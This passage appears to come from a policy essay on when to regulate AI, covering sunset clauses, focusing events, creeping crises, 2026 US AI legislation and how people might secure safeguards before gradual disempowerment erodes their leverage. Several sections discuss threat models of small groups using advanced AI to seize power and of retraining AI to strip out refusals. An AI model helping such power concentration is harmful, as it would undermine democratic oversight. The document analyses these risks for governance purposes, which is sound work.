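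These results make it harder to defend waiting as neutral. If a government postpones rules while it studies the problem, competition sets the pace of adoption, in place of the gradual approach that Acemoglu and Lensman recommend. That pace may be too fast for anyone to learn much before firms have committed themselves. Choi and colleagues suggest that governments could make firms liable for more of the harm or weaken the advantage of being first. They see a case for regulating risky products directly, as the EU's AI Act does, where governments can't do enough of this.

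### Leaving problems to later AI

Another argument for waiting is that more capable AI may be able to solve the problems itself. Future systems could be better than people at economics, law and institutional design, and their work could be far cheaper. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that if trends continue until AI contributes as much research effort as humans do, AI's contribution will then keep growing at least 25-fold a year. At that rate, a question that would take AI systems two years to answer could take them about a month if they started a year later, provided they can divide up the work. Spending years on it now might then be a waste.

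MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that superintelligent AI that reliably does what people intend could solve some problems, but they argue that other problems will arrive first. For example, a small group might use advanced AI to seize power before anyone has an AI adviser they can trust.

Some solutions also take time that AI can't easily shorten. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technological and political changes of the past century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Better analysis would have helped, but people would still have needed time to think, argue and agree. Similarly, a country would need time to debate and adopt a better constitution, even though AI might design one in an afternoon. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want work on slow-moving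 institutions to start early. They also want early agreements to share power, because rivals may accept them more readily before they know who will win.

Precedents are another problem with waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to design rules early for areas that have few, such as the rights of digital beings and property claims in space. If nobody does, officials may improvise the first rules under pressure, and later AI advisers will have to work around the claims people have based on those rules.

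Leaving a problem to later AI also assumes that people will still be able to act on its advice. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about gradual disempowerment, voters and workers could receive excellent advice but have little power to get anyone to follow it. Deferral makes the most sense for problems that are mainly intellectual and don't need an answer soon, such as how to tax industries that don't exist yet.

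### Temporary rules

A government that is unwilling either to wait or to commit itself can pass a rule with a sunset clause, which ends the rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. If the rule turns out to be a mistake, the clause saves only the costs that would have come after the expiry date. In the earlier example, the whole compliance cost of 60 came at the start, so a sunset clause would save nothing. If half of it came after the expiry date, the clause would make acting now better than waiting.

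Acemoglu and Lensman include a temporary rule in their model. Sectors in which the new technology could do relatively little damage may adopt it freely, while the others have to wait until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although the term usually refers to supervised trials. If firms in every sector bear less than the full damage they cause, some version of this rule is better than no regulation. Unlike a uniform tax, it can also change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. But the regulator needs a rough idea of where the technology would do the most harm.

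Expiry dates don't guarantee that lawmakers will look at the evidence. The US ban on assault weapons ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. Some of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire in 2005, but Congress kept extending them until 2020. Temporary rules can also be weak while they are in force, because a company may do the minimum and wait for them to expire instead of changing how it works.

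A rule may also expire before there is evidence of whether it worked. For example, a three-year rule on hiring in audit offices would end long before anyone could see whether it had prevented a shortage. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by funding a study when they pass the rule and by basing the end date on how long the harm would take to appear.

A temporary restriction is usually easier to end than a temporary permission. Companies can generally start using a technology once a restriction ends, but by the time a permission expires, they may have dismissed the staff who used to do the work, and their customers may expect the new service. Enforcing the expiry could then cause more disruption than refusing permission in the first place.

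The two-stage policy of Guerreiro and colleagues avoids part of this difficulty by keeping the number of users small until the regulator approves a full release. If officials can't agree, the limit stays in place, whereas a restriction with a sunset clause would lapse. The limit is the safer default when adoption would be hard to reverse, but a political deadlock could then keep a useful product from most people for years.

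## The case for preparing to act in a crisis

The arguments for acting early and for waiting both assume that a government can choose when to act, which many researchers who study lawmaking doubt. They think legislatures leave most known problems alone for years, then act within months when something goes visibly wrong. Anyone who accepts this should use the quiet years to draft a bill and find allies for it, so that politicians have a sensible one to pass when they suddenly want to act.

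### Problems, proposals and politics

The standard theory comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on US health and transport policy in the late 1970s. His 1984 book argues that policy emerges from three "streams" that run largely independently, rather than from a sequence in which a government notices a problem, commissions solutions and picks the best one. The first stream is problems competing for attention. The second is proposals, which specialists circulate and revise for years until they look workable and affordable. The third is politics, which covers elections, the national mood and whether the people in office want to act. Major change becomes possible in a policy window, a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide.

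Attention can jump to a new problem in a day, but a workable proposal takes much longer to develop. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that people who start drafting when a crisis begins will often finish after attention has moved on, and that most windows for policy change close unused. The successful advocates Kingdon describes therefore wait "in and around government with their solutions at hand" and attach them to whatever suitable problem comes along. Cairney and Zahariadis add that politicians may give a problem sustained attention only once they know a solution exists.

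Problems often reach politicians through a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm that draws public and political attention. Kingdon used the term loosely, but the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined it more precisely in *After Disaster*, which studies earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. By his definition, a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It harms a particular place or community, or reveals that such harm is possible, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time.

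Birkland called these "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance which of them will change anything. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. School shootings get enormous attention in the United States but seldom lead to new laws. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) suggests that on such divisive subjects each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. It also cites research in which policy windows opened after several similar events, and rarely after one.

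The US drug law of 1962 shows how much it can matter to have a proposal ready before a crisis. Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the drug industry in 1959, mainly over its prices. In 1961 he introduced a bill that would have weakened drug patents and made companies prove that their products worked. By June 1962 his colleagues had removed much of it. In July, the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Congress then passed a strengthened bill unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it in October.

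The law only partly addressed what had gone wrong. Kelsey had been able to hold thalidomide back under a 1938 safety law, and the main new requirement was proof that a drug works, which thalidomide might well have met. The tighter rules for drug trials were more relevant, because the company had given samples to over a thousand American doctors. The patent measures, which were closest to Kefauver's original purpose, were dropped. The scandal got the law passed, but much of its content came from a bill written for other reasons. Because most of the victims lived abroad, the disaster was largely a near miss for the United States. A country may therefore not need a catastrophe of its own before it acts.

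### Chatham House on global AI rules

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to international rules for AI. They argue that binding global rules are nearly impossible at present. The United States has little reason to constrain an industry it leads, and China won't accept inspections that give outsiders access to its companies' models and training methods. Smaller powers worry more about losing access to the technology. Better-designed summits won't change these interests, but a crisis might, because inaction would then hurt everyone and those who usually block agreement would be temporarily weakened.

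In this account, four factors determine whether a crisis leads to effective rules. People have to see the incident as a shared threat rather than one company's or country's failure. Someone needs the authority to act quickly, and others have to accept that authority as legitimate. Institutions and procedures for carrying out decisions must already exist, since crises rarely create them from nothing. Finally, governments and companies need enough common interest to keep the reforms going after the alarm has passed.

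The 2008 financial crisis is their most successful case. Banks were failing in all the major economies at once, which gave governments similar reasons to cooperate, and officials understood how the panic was spreading. Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed. The reforms included stricter international capital rules for banks and the Financial Stability Board, which replaced an earlier forum and still monitors the system. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, even though the crisis had hurt them too.

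In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It encrypted files at about a third of trusts in Britain's National Health Service. Britain's recently founded National Cyber Security Centre could coordinate the response because people trusted its expertise. The government then centralised its handling of cyberattacks. Internationally, the attack helped clarify that hospitals should be off limits, but it produced few new rules because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared plan.

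COVID-19 did far more damage but, in Wilkinson and colleagues' view, left few lasting international institutions. Governments argued over where the virus came from and competed for vaccines, while the World Health Organization had no enforcement powers.

They derive a long list of preparations from these cases. Governments should draft treaties in separable parts, so that negotiators can pick the ones that fit the crisis, and agree in advance on "red lines" that would activate them. National AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, should have a formal role in emergencies. Governments should also set up emergency powers with defined triggers and judicial limits, and private channels between rivals, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened after the Cuban missile crisis. Companies should build ways to shut systems down and share information about failures.

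Three cases are too few to establish which of the four factors mattered most, and Wilkinson and colleagues already knew the outcomes when they identified the factors. One of their best examples of advance drafting also didn't involve a crisis. US officials had a text for phasing out hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before other countries agreed to it in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. Some AI laws have also passed without a disaster, including the European Union's AI Act in 2024 and California's law on frontier models in 2025. The claim that action requires a crisis is therefore most plausible for binding agreements between rivals such as the United States and China.

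Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best" and say they do not want a crisis. Their recommendations don't depend on one, because a draft treaty would be just as useful if an election or improved relations between governments created the opportunity. But the draft would be useless after a disaster too severe for anyone to recover from.

### Slow losses may never produce an event

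A gradual loss of human influence meets almost no part of Birkland's definition. It is neither sudden nor rare, it affects people in every industry and region, and specialists may notice it years before the public does. In the invented audit office that stopped hiring juniors, there was no single event that a newspaper could have reported.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) calls this kind of trouble a creeping crisis, meaning a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time, is foreshadowed by smaller incidents, receives uneven attention and never gets an adequate response. AIDS is one of its examples. People in the United States had been dying of it for years, but the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died in 1985. Dutch experts similarly warned about organised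 crime for years before the murder of a lawyer in Amsterdam in 2019 made it a political priority.

A creeping crisis gives a government time to act, but it is likely to waste that time for several reasons. Officials may treat a symptom successfully, and attention then fades while the cause remains. Politicians may avoid the subject because taking it up would reveal their earlier neglect. If nobody measures the problem, it may never reach policymakers. Society may also depend on whatever is causing the harm, as it does on cheap antibiotics, and choose to live with the consequences. Boin and colleagues add that when a long-foreseeable crisis breaks out, people lose faith in the institutions that should have prevented it, which makes the response harder. This loss of faith would be especially damaging if gradual disempowerment had already weakened those institutions.

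DeLeo and colleagues offer some evidence on how slow problems gain attention. They counted mentions of infectious diseases in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record* from 1995 to 2020. Of the six outbreaks or groups of outbreaks they examined, only SARS and COVID-19 had a statistically significant effect on mentions in both publications. Cases of both diseases rose quickly, but swine flu also spread fast, so speed can't be the whole explanation.

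Slowly rising numbers can still lead to some action. While bird flu lingered for years without becoming a human pandemic, US policymakers reviewed how they organised responses to health emergencies and who would be liable for vaccines. DeLeo and colleagues expect this kind of warning to lead to preparation for a hazard more often than prevention. For AI, preparation might mean retraining schemes and unemployment insurance, which would help people who lose their jobs but do little to preserve their influence over employers or the state.

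One argument for preparing for a crisis is that slow problems often cause sudden ones. If an AI provider failed for a week, thousands of offices might discover that their remaining staff could no longer do the work. One of Wilkinson and colleagues' scenarios is the simultaneous failure of several providers. An event like this would reveal a dependence that had built up over years, and an advocate with a bill on staffing or backup systems could use it to win support. But the easiest response would be to make the AI services more reliable, which could leave people depending on them even more.

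### What has stood in for a disaster

Governments have acted on some slow problems without a disaster to prompt them. Measurements played a large part in persuading them to protect the ozone layer, the part of the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage it. In May 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. Governments agreed to cut CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs were causing the Antarctic loss.

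The "ozone hole" was over remote Antarctica and had no identifiable victims, but its discovery was a shock and it was easy to picture. The discovery relied on measurements that began in the 1950s, long before anyone knew they would need them. It also helped negotiators that a few companies made most CFCs and that substitutes were feasible.

Gradual disempowerment has no single measure like this. Economists could track wages as a share of national income, the number of beginners each profession trains, or how often officials overrule an AI system's recommendation. Even with good data, people might still disagree about what caused a change, as they do over early-career hiring. But a government that starts collecting figures only after people become alarmed will have no earlier figures to compare them with.

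Tobacco control relied heavily on litigation. Strong statistical evidence linked smoking to lung cancer by 1950, but smokers who sued the companies lost for decades, often because juries thought they had chosen the risk. In 1994 Mississippi tried a different argument and sued for the public money spent treating sick smokers. Other states followed, and in 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to accept limits on advertising. The lawsuits also brought out internal documents showing what the companies had known. Attitudes had long been changing, and Cairney and Zahariadis describe how tobacco, once valued as a source of jobs and tax, came to be seen as part of a public health "epidemic".

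States could use the same approach if AI caused them measurable losses, such as lower payroll tax revenue. But they would have trouble finding a defendant, because a firm that lawfully replaces its staff with software has wronged nobody in particular, whereas the tobacco companies had deceived their customers. Litigation is better suited to harms that a company knew about and hid.

Scheduled reviews can also bring a slow problem back onto the agenda without a new scandal. The Montreal Protocol requires its members to reassess its controls at least every four years, using up-to-date science. If they cannot agree unanimously, a qualified majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds all members. The original agreement only halved the use of the main CFCs, but in 1990 its members agreed to eliminate them by 2000.

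A review carries more weight when inaction will have consequences by a known date. In the early 1980s, official forecasts showed that the US Social Security system would soon be unable to pay pensions on time. In 1983 Congress passed a rescue that included gradually raising the retirement age, which was probably unpopular with voters. Forecasts now show another shortfall in the early 2030s, which Congress has known about for years but not fixed. This suggests that the approaching deadline did more than the forecast to make Congress act in 1983.

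### Agreed trigger points

If a slow change won't produce an obvious event, people can decide in advance what will count as one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests this for the period when AI begins to speed up its own development. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about a "boiling the frog" problem, in which each advance is too modest to convince people that anything serious is happening. They propose agreeing on a clear trigger point, such as when AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers.

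This threshold is hard to measure because the result depends on which work is counted. Suppose a research team spends 60 hours a week writing code and running experiments, and 40 hours deciding what to try. If AI takes over all the coding and experiments, it has automated 60% of the team's old work, and the trigger has been reached. But if the researchers then spend all 100 of their hours deciding what to try, AI is doing 60 of the 160 hours' worth of current work, or about 38%, and by that measure the trigger hasn't been reached. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could choose the second method, so the agreement would have to specify the method and who does the counting.

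A trigger point would also have to be tied to a specific response, or reaching it may lead only to news coverage. Wilkinson and colleagues give an example from banking, where regulators score large banks on their importance to the global financial system. A bank that crosses a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital. This works because regulators have the data and the legal power before any bank reaches the threshold.

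Politicians can weaken automatic consequences. In 2011 the US Congress passed a law that would cut spending automatically if it failed to agree on a plan to reduce the deficit. It failed, the cuts began in 2013, and by 2019 Congress had loosened the resulting limits four times. For slow AI harms, a trigger that forces a decision may be more realistic. If wages fell below a set share of national income for two years running, a legislature might have to hold a recorded vote on measures it had already drafted. The share could fall for reasons unrelated to AI, but a false alarm would then lead only to an unnecessary debate.

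### The politics of 2026

Events in the United States in 2026 suggest that politicians do not need a disaster before they take AI seriously. In April, Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which was far better than earlier systems at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate after this, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing the national security risks. The announcement was sudden and revealed possible harm, so it fits much of Birkland's definition even though no catastrophe had occurred.

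Legislators had proposals ready when the attention came. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. On 23 July, only seven weeks later according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, they introduced its section on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Kingdon would have recognised this tactic of separating a more acceptable part from a larger plan. Bullock thought the full draft would do more harm than good as written, because it would have overridden too many state AI laws.

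Pressure also came from inside the industry. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate.

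Congress paid attention but passed nothing. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported in mid-September that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. Other senators had proposed an AI "kill switch" and a ban on superintelligence, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found that senators expected none of these bills to move. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, counted 11 AI bills that had cleared committee in the House over the summer, none of which had reached the floor.

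The obstacle seems to have been politics, the third of Kingdon's streams. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cited a lack of consensus and Trump's continued opposition to regulation. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) judged that the window for action before November's midterm elections had "essentially shut".

A possible focusing event followed between 11 and 17 November, when outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault grounded flights across the country. The Associated Press reported that the outages drew attention to AI, though the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected to each other or caused by a cyberattack. There was an indirect connection to AI, because organisations were hurrying to patch software flaws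 that it had found, and patches can themselves cause failures. The director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on this patching. If that is right, at least one outage was partly structural, because it came from an institution's response to AI.

By early December, Hashim and colleagues were describing the newest bills as the strongest yet. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, which they thought would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. This bill comes closest to addressing structural risk, since a slower pace would give schools, employers and courts more time to adapt. None of the three main proposals was law by 4 December. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that this Congress doesn't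 pass before its term ends in early January.

The one quick response concerned a narrow technical problem that already had a solution. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, the National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to newer standards, and both companies moved up their own upgrades. Cryptographers had spent years developing those standards because they feared quantum computers, not AI.

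The year's events therefore count against the idea that attention requires a disaster, but they leave open whether binding federal law requires one. Eight months is a short time for Congress, and the outcome is weak evidence about slow harms because most of the bills concern the dangers of individual models. A better test would be whether a legislature adopts a binding rule on a slow AI harm mainly because of published figures. Such a rule might require large employers to keep training beginners, or keep certain public decisions in human hands. The evidence would be stronger if places that publish such figures acted sooner than similar places that don't. Measurement would seem unable to replace an event if the figures got worse for five years while a workable bill sat in committee, or if a major AI accident were followed only by laws against that type of accident.

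Researchers would need to decide in advance what counts as an open window, such as a scheduled floor vote or sponsors from both parties. Otherwise they could explain any bill's passage or failure by claiming afterwards that a window had or hadn't opened. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis report a long-standing complaint that people often use Kingdon's terms to mean different things.

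### The costs of making law in a crisis

Laws made in a crisis can be hasty. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which gave members little time to study its surveillance powers. Drafting laws in advance reduces this problem, but it also favors whoever has a draft ready, whether or not that draft suits the crisis. An AI company could prepare a bill as easily as a safety group could, and AI companies have more money to spend on it.

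Lawmakers may also blame the wrong cause. If Congress had legislated on AI in the week of the November outages, it would have been responding to a cyberattack for which there was no evidence. Even when the cause is clear, governments may not learn much from it. DeLeo and colleagues examined 11 laws that Congress passed in response to COVID-19 between March and August 2020, and found that they dealt with relief and treatment, not with preventing another pandemic. These laws came early in the pandemic, so they are only weak evidence about what governments eventually learn. But Birkland has since criticised his original theory, in which focusing events lead to learning about the underlying problem, as "rather mechanistic".

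Emergency powers can outlast the emergency. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the US government expanded during wars and depressions and never shrank all the way back afterwards. Employers began withholding income tax from most Americans' wages in 1943 to help pay for the Second World War, and they still do. Every year for more than two decades, presidents renewed the national emergency declared in September 2001.

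This persistence is partly why crises attract reformers, who want their measures to last. The Financial Stability Board is still useful long after the panic that created it. But a government that wanted to silence its opponents could do great damage with a power to shut down AI systems or seize companies' data. Concentrated power is also one of the structural risks the rules are supposed to reduce. Wilkinson and colleagues want courts and transparency rules to limit any emergency regime. Drafters could also add a sunset clause. These limits should be easier to agree on in a quiet year, when neither party knows which will be in office during the emergency.

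## The case for safeguards before powerful actors can block them

Preparing for a crisis makes sense only if voters and legislators will still have the power to act when one comes, and some people doubt that they will. According to the gradual disempowerment argument, people lose influence as governments and employers come to need them less. If so, the companies and officials who benefit can use their gains to resist limits. People should therefore win protections while they still have bargaining power.

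People who want a change may be unable to make anyone agree to it, even if it would take little money or effort. This concern differs from the general case for acting early, which is that changing course takes more money and effort over time.

### What governments need from people

Kulveit and colleagues focus on governments' need for taxes, soldiers and officials. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that governments extended political rights and paid for schools partly because they needed educated workers and motivated armies. Even dictatorships depend on people, for example to staff the police.

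A government's employees can also refuse to obey it. Soldiers may disobey an order to attack civilians, or stand aside while others overthrow the government, so rulers have to be careful how they treat the population their soldiers come from. Officials use their own judgement when they apply the law. A government with automated forces and ministries would face fewer of these checks, and AI surveillance could help it stop protests before they grew. If most of its revenue also came from AI profits, it would lose little by neglecting schools or restricting rights.

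The economy, the state and culture can keep each other in check, as when governments regulate companies or public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence can spread between them just as easily. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking.

Remedies can also shift a burden from one area to another. A universal income, for example, would leave citizens dependent on the state. A government that protected people from manipulative AI-made media would gain more control over what they read and watch, at a time when it needed their cooperation less. Giving voters more power over the government would help limit that control, but it would leave the state more exposed to whatever was shaping voters' opinions.

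These examples show that a remedy can create a new weakness and still be worth having. A household that depends on a state income is better off than one with no income.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Most safeguards need the consent of people who might prefer not to have them. An example in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* shows why rivals might agree to share power only before they know who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a guaranteed 20% of power and resources after superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives with a 20% chance of controlling everything. Both options are worth 20% on average, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a country to prefer the guarantee.

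This is because a country's first fifth of the world's resources would matter more to it than its last. Suppose the value of a share is its square root, so that everything is worth 1. A guaranteed 20% is then worth about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth only 0.2. A rival with an 80% chance of winning would value a guaranteed 80% at 0.89 and its chance of everything at 0.8, so both countries gain by signing. Once the race is over, the winner has no reason to sign, because it already has everything and sharing would reduce its value from 1 to 0.89 or 0.45, depending on which country won.

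The opportunity shrinks well before the race ends. With these values, a favourite whose chance of winning is *p* will accept any share of at least *p*², so it will give up at most 1 − *p*².

| Favourite's chance of winning | Largest share it would give up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 99% | 2% |
| 100% | 0% |

A favourite with a 90% chance would therefore reject the original 80:20 deal. Overconfidence can similarly prevent agreement. If each country thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, each will demand at least 56%, so no deal is possible. A leader who values power in proportion to its size gains nothing from the guarantee, and one who cares mainly about total dominance will prefer the gamble.

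The winner could also break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI might solve this, for example by letting two countries verify that each other's automated armies would obey a treaty. But the winner may already be clear by the time this kind of verification is possible. Until then, a deal is more believable if the loser would keep some means of retaliating, such as control of part of the chip supply.

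The same reasoning applies within a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse think virtually all Americans might now agree that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain that much power from AI, those people will have more reason to oppose restrictions.

### How long AI researchers will have leverage

MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that AI researchers have influence they will soon lose. Researchers could form a "union of concerned computer scientists" and refuse to work for any company or government that crossed certain red lines. They would have to do it before AI automates their work, because a company that doesn't need them could ignore their refusal.

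OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives some idea of how far this has gone. In October the company's agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, higher than the March figure for the shorter tasks. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

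OpenAI says that humans are "still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The figures support this, since the agents failed more than half of the tasks in both groups. If most of OpenAI's researchers resigned tomorrow, its work would probably slow badly.

Partial automation could even strengthen some researchers' position. If agents did everything except one difficult step, the few people who could do that step could hold up the rest of the work. But a company would find it easier to keep a few people happy than a few thousand. Researchers may also struggle to judge how much time they have left. An assessment for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The 1,100 employees who signed July's open letter showed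 they could organise, although signing a letter is much easier than giving up a job.

### Why elites extended the vote

The spread of voting rights in the nineteenth century is useful evidence about how people can turn temporary power into a lasting safeguard. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that wealthy elites gave the vote to people who would probably use it to tax them because the elites feared revolution. In their account, people would not have believed a promise of money, because an elite that kept its power could stop paying as soon as the danger passed.

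Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the elite can pay the poor at most 10 a year, a revolution would bring the poor 6 a year, and everyone values next year's income at 90% of this year's. The vote would let the poor collect 10 every year, worth 100 in total, while a revolution would be worth 60. But the poor are well enough organised to revolt in only one year out of 20. If the elite pays them only in those years, they can expect 14.5 in total, including the payment they get now. Since that is less than the 60 they would get from a revolution, they would rather revolt, so the elite gives them the vote.

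If the poor could revolt in seven years out of ten, the same payments would be worth 73 to them, and they would accept the money without the vote. A group that poses a constant threat may therefore win money but no share of power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced a welfare state long before it became a real democracy in 1919.

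Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) published a correction to the paper. The prediction is least reliable when threats are moderately frequent, because the elite might then pay once and delay granting the vote until the next threat.

The British evidence fits the theory fairly well. Riots preceded the Reform Act of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". More unrest came before the act of 1867, which expanded the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927, although the First World War must explain part of that.

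Acemoglu and Robinson accept that fear of revolution was not the only cause, and that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably contributed, especially to women's suffrage. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands all made democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany. But it also notes that large demonstrations have often failed to produce any obvious reform.

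If the theory is right, people whose bargaining power is temporary should ask for a say in future decisions rather than payments, which can stop. A government that introduced a universal income to calm displaced workers might end it once they could no longer cause trouble.

However, the model assumes that an elite cannot take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that it is difficult to exclude people once they can vote and have formed parties. Yet in France, which introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, new restrictions took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850. Louis Napoleon seized power the following year.

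The threat of strikes or revolt may partly deter those in power from taking away people's votes, and AI could weaken both threats. The history therefore shows that people can turn a moment of strength into lasting rights, but it is much weaker evidence on whether those rights would survive if that strength never returned.

### Oil wealth and democracy

Oil-rich countries offer a more direct test because their governments depend less on taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite these "rentier states" as evidence that governments become less responsive when they need their citizens less, and that such governments can use their wealth to keep elites and the army loyal.

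Political scientists disagree about whether oil has this effect. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that oil-rich countries may differ from others in many ways unrelated to oil. They followed individual countries over time, in some cases starting in the nineteenth century, and found that rising oil income did not generally make them less democratic.

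Jørgen Andersen and Ross answered in 2014 that foreign companies had kept most of the oil profits until the 1970s, when many governments nationalised the industry. They found that oil did help autocrats resist democracy after that. This seems a good reply, although it leaves a much shorter period to study.

If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who collects the profits from AI. A government that taxed or owned a leading AI company might come to resemble an oil state after nationalisation. Most countries have no such company, so their governments might keep depending on ordinary taxpayers even as more of their economies' profits went abroad.

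Norway was a stable democracy before it found large oil fields in 1969, and it still is. This supports building strong institutions before the money arrives. But Norway's government still needs soldiers, officials and a productive workforce, and AI might replace all of them.

### Which safeguards would be hard to remove

A safeguard is self-enforcing if the people who could remove it would lose more than they gained by doing so. Whether that is true depends more on who could change the safeguard than on how strict it sounds.

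| Safeguard | Who could remove it | What might stop them |
|---|---|---|
| State income for displaced workers | A majority in a budget vote | Recipients' votes |
| Law requiring people to make certain decisions | A later majority | Voters who still value the rule |
| Constitutional right | A larger majority, or a government that ignores the courts | Officials and soldiers who refuse to go along |
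| Data centres and chip production spread across several democracies | No single government | Other countries could withhold supplies |
| AI trained not to help anyone seize power | Whoever can retrain it | Outsiders who can detect the change |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as requiring human oversight and taxing AI revenues progressively. As ordinary laws, these would be fairly easy to pass but also to repeal. MacAskill and Moorhouse want democratic countries to share data centres and the production of essential chip components, which would be harder for any one government to reverse.

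They also suggest that developers could train AI to refuse to help with extreme attempts to gain power, even legal ones. These refusals would partly replace the check that soldiers provide when they disobey orders. But developers would have to decide in advance what the AI should do if, for example, a president gave an order that might violate the constitution. A government that controlled the training could also remove the refusals.

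Making a safeguard permanent has a drawback, because later voters may have good reasons to change it. One sensible approach is to entrench people's ability to change course, through elections, access to information and the right to organise, and leave particular policies open to repeal. If a majority gives up fair elections, it may never get the chance to restore them, as it could with a repealed tax on AI.

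### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios like Kulveit and colleagues' are implausible because hardly anyone in them fights back. In these scenarios, each loss of influence makes the next more likely, but there is no negative feedback, in which harm provokes people to organise and slow the process down. They also tend to treat the whole world alike, although the European Union and China have very different institutions from the United States and may adopt AI at different speeds.

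Jedlička expects conflict to start before AI can replace most people, and uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of a technological singularity. If enough people believe that AI is about to displace them, their reaction could halt or redirect its development. Many of the workers at risk are highly skilled, which may help them to organise. Hollywood writers, for example, won limits on the use of AI by striking in 2023.

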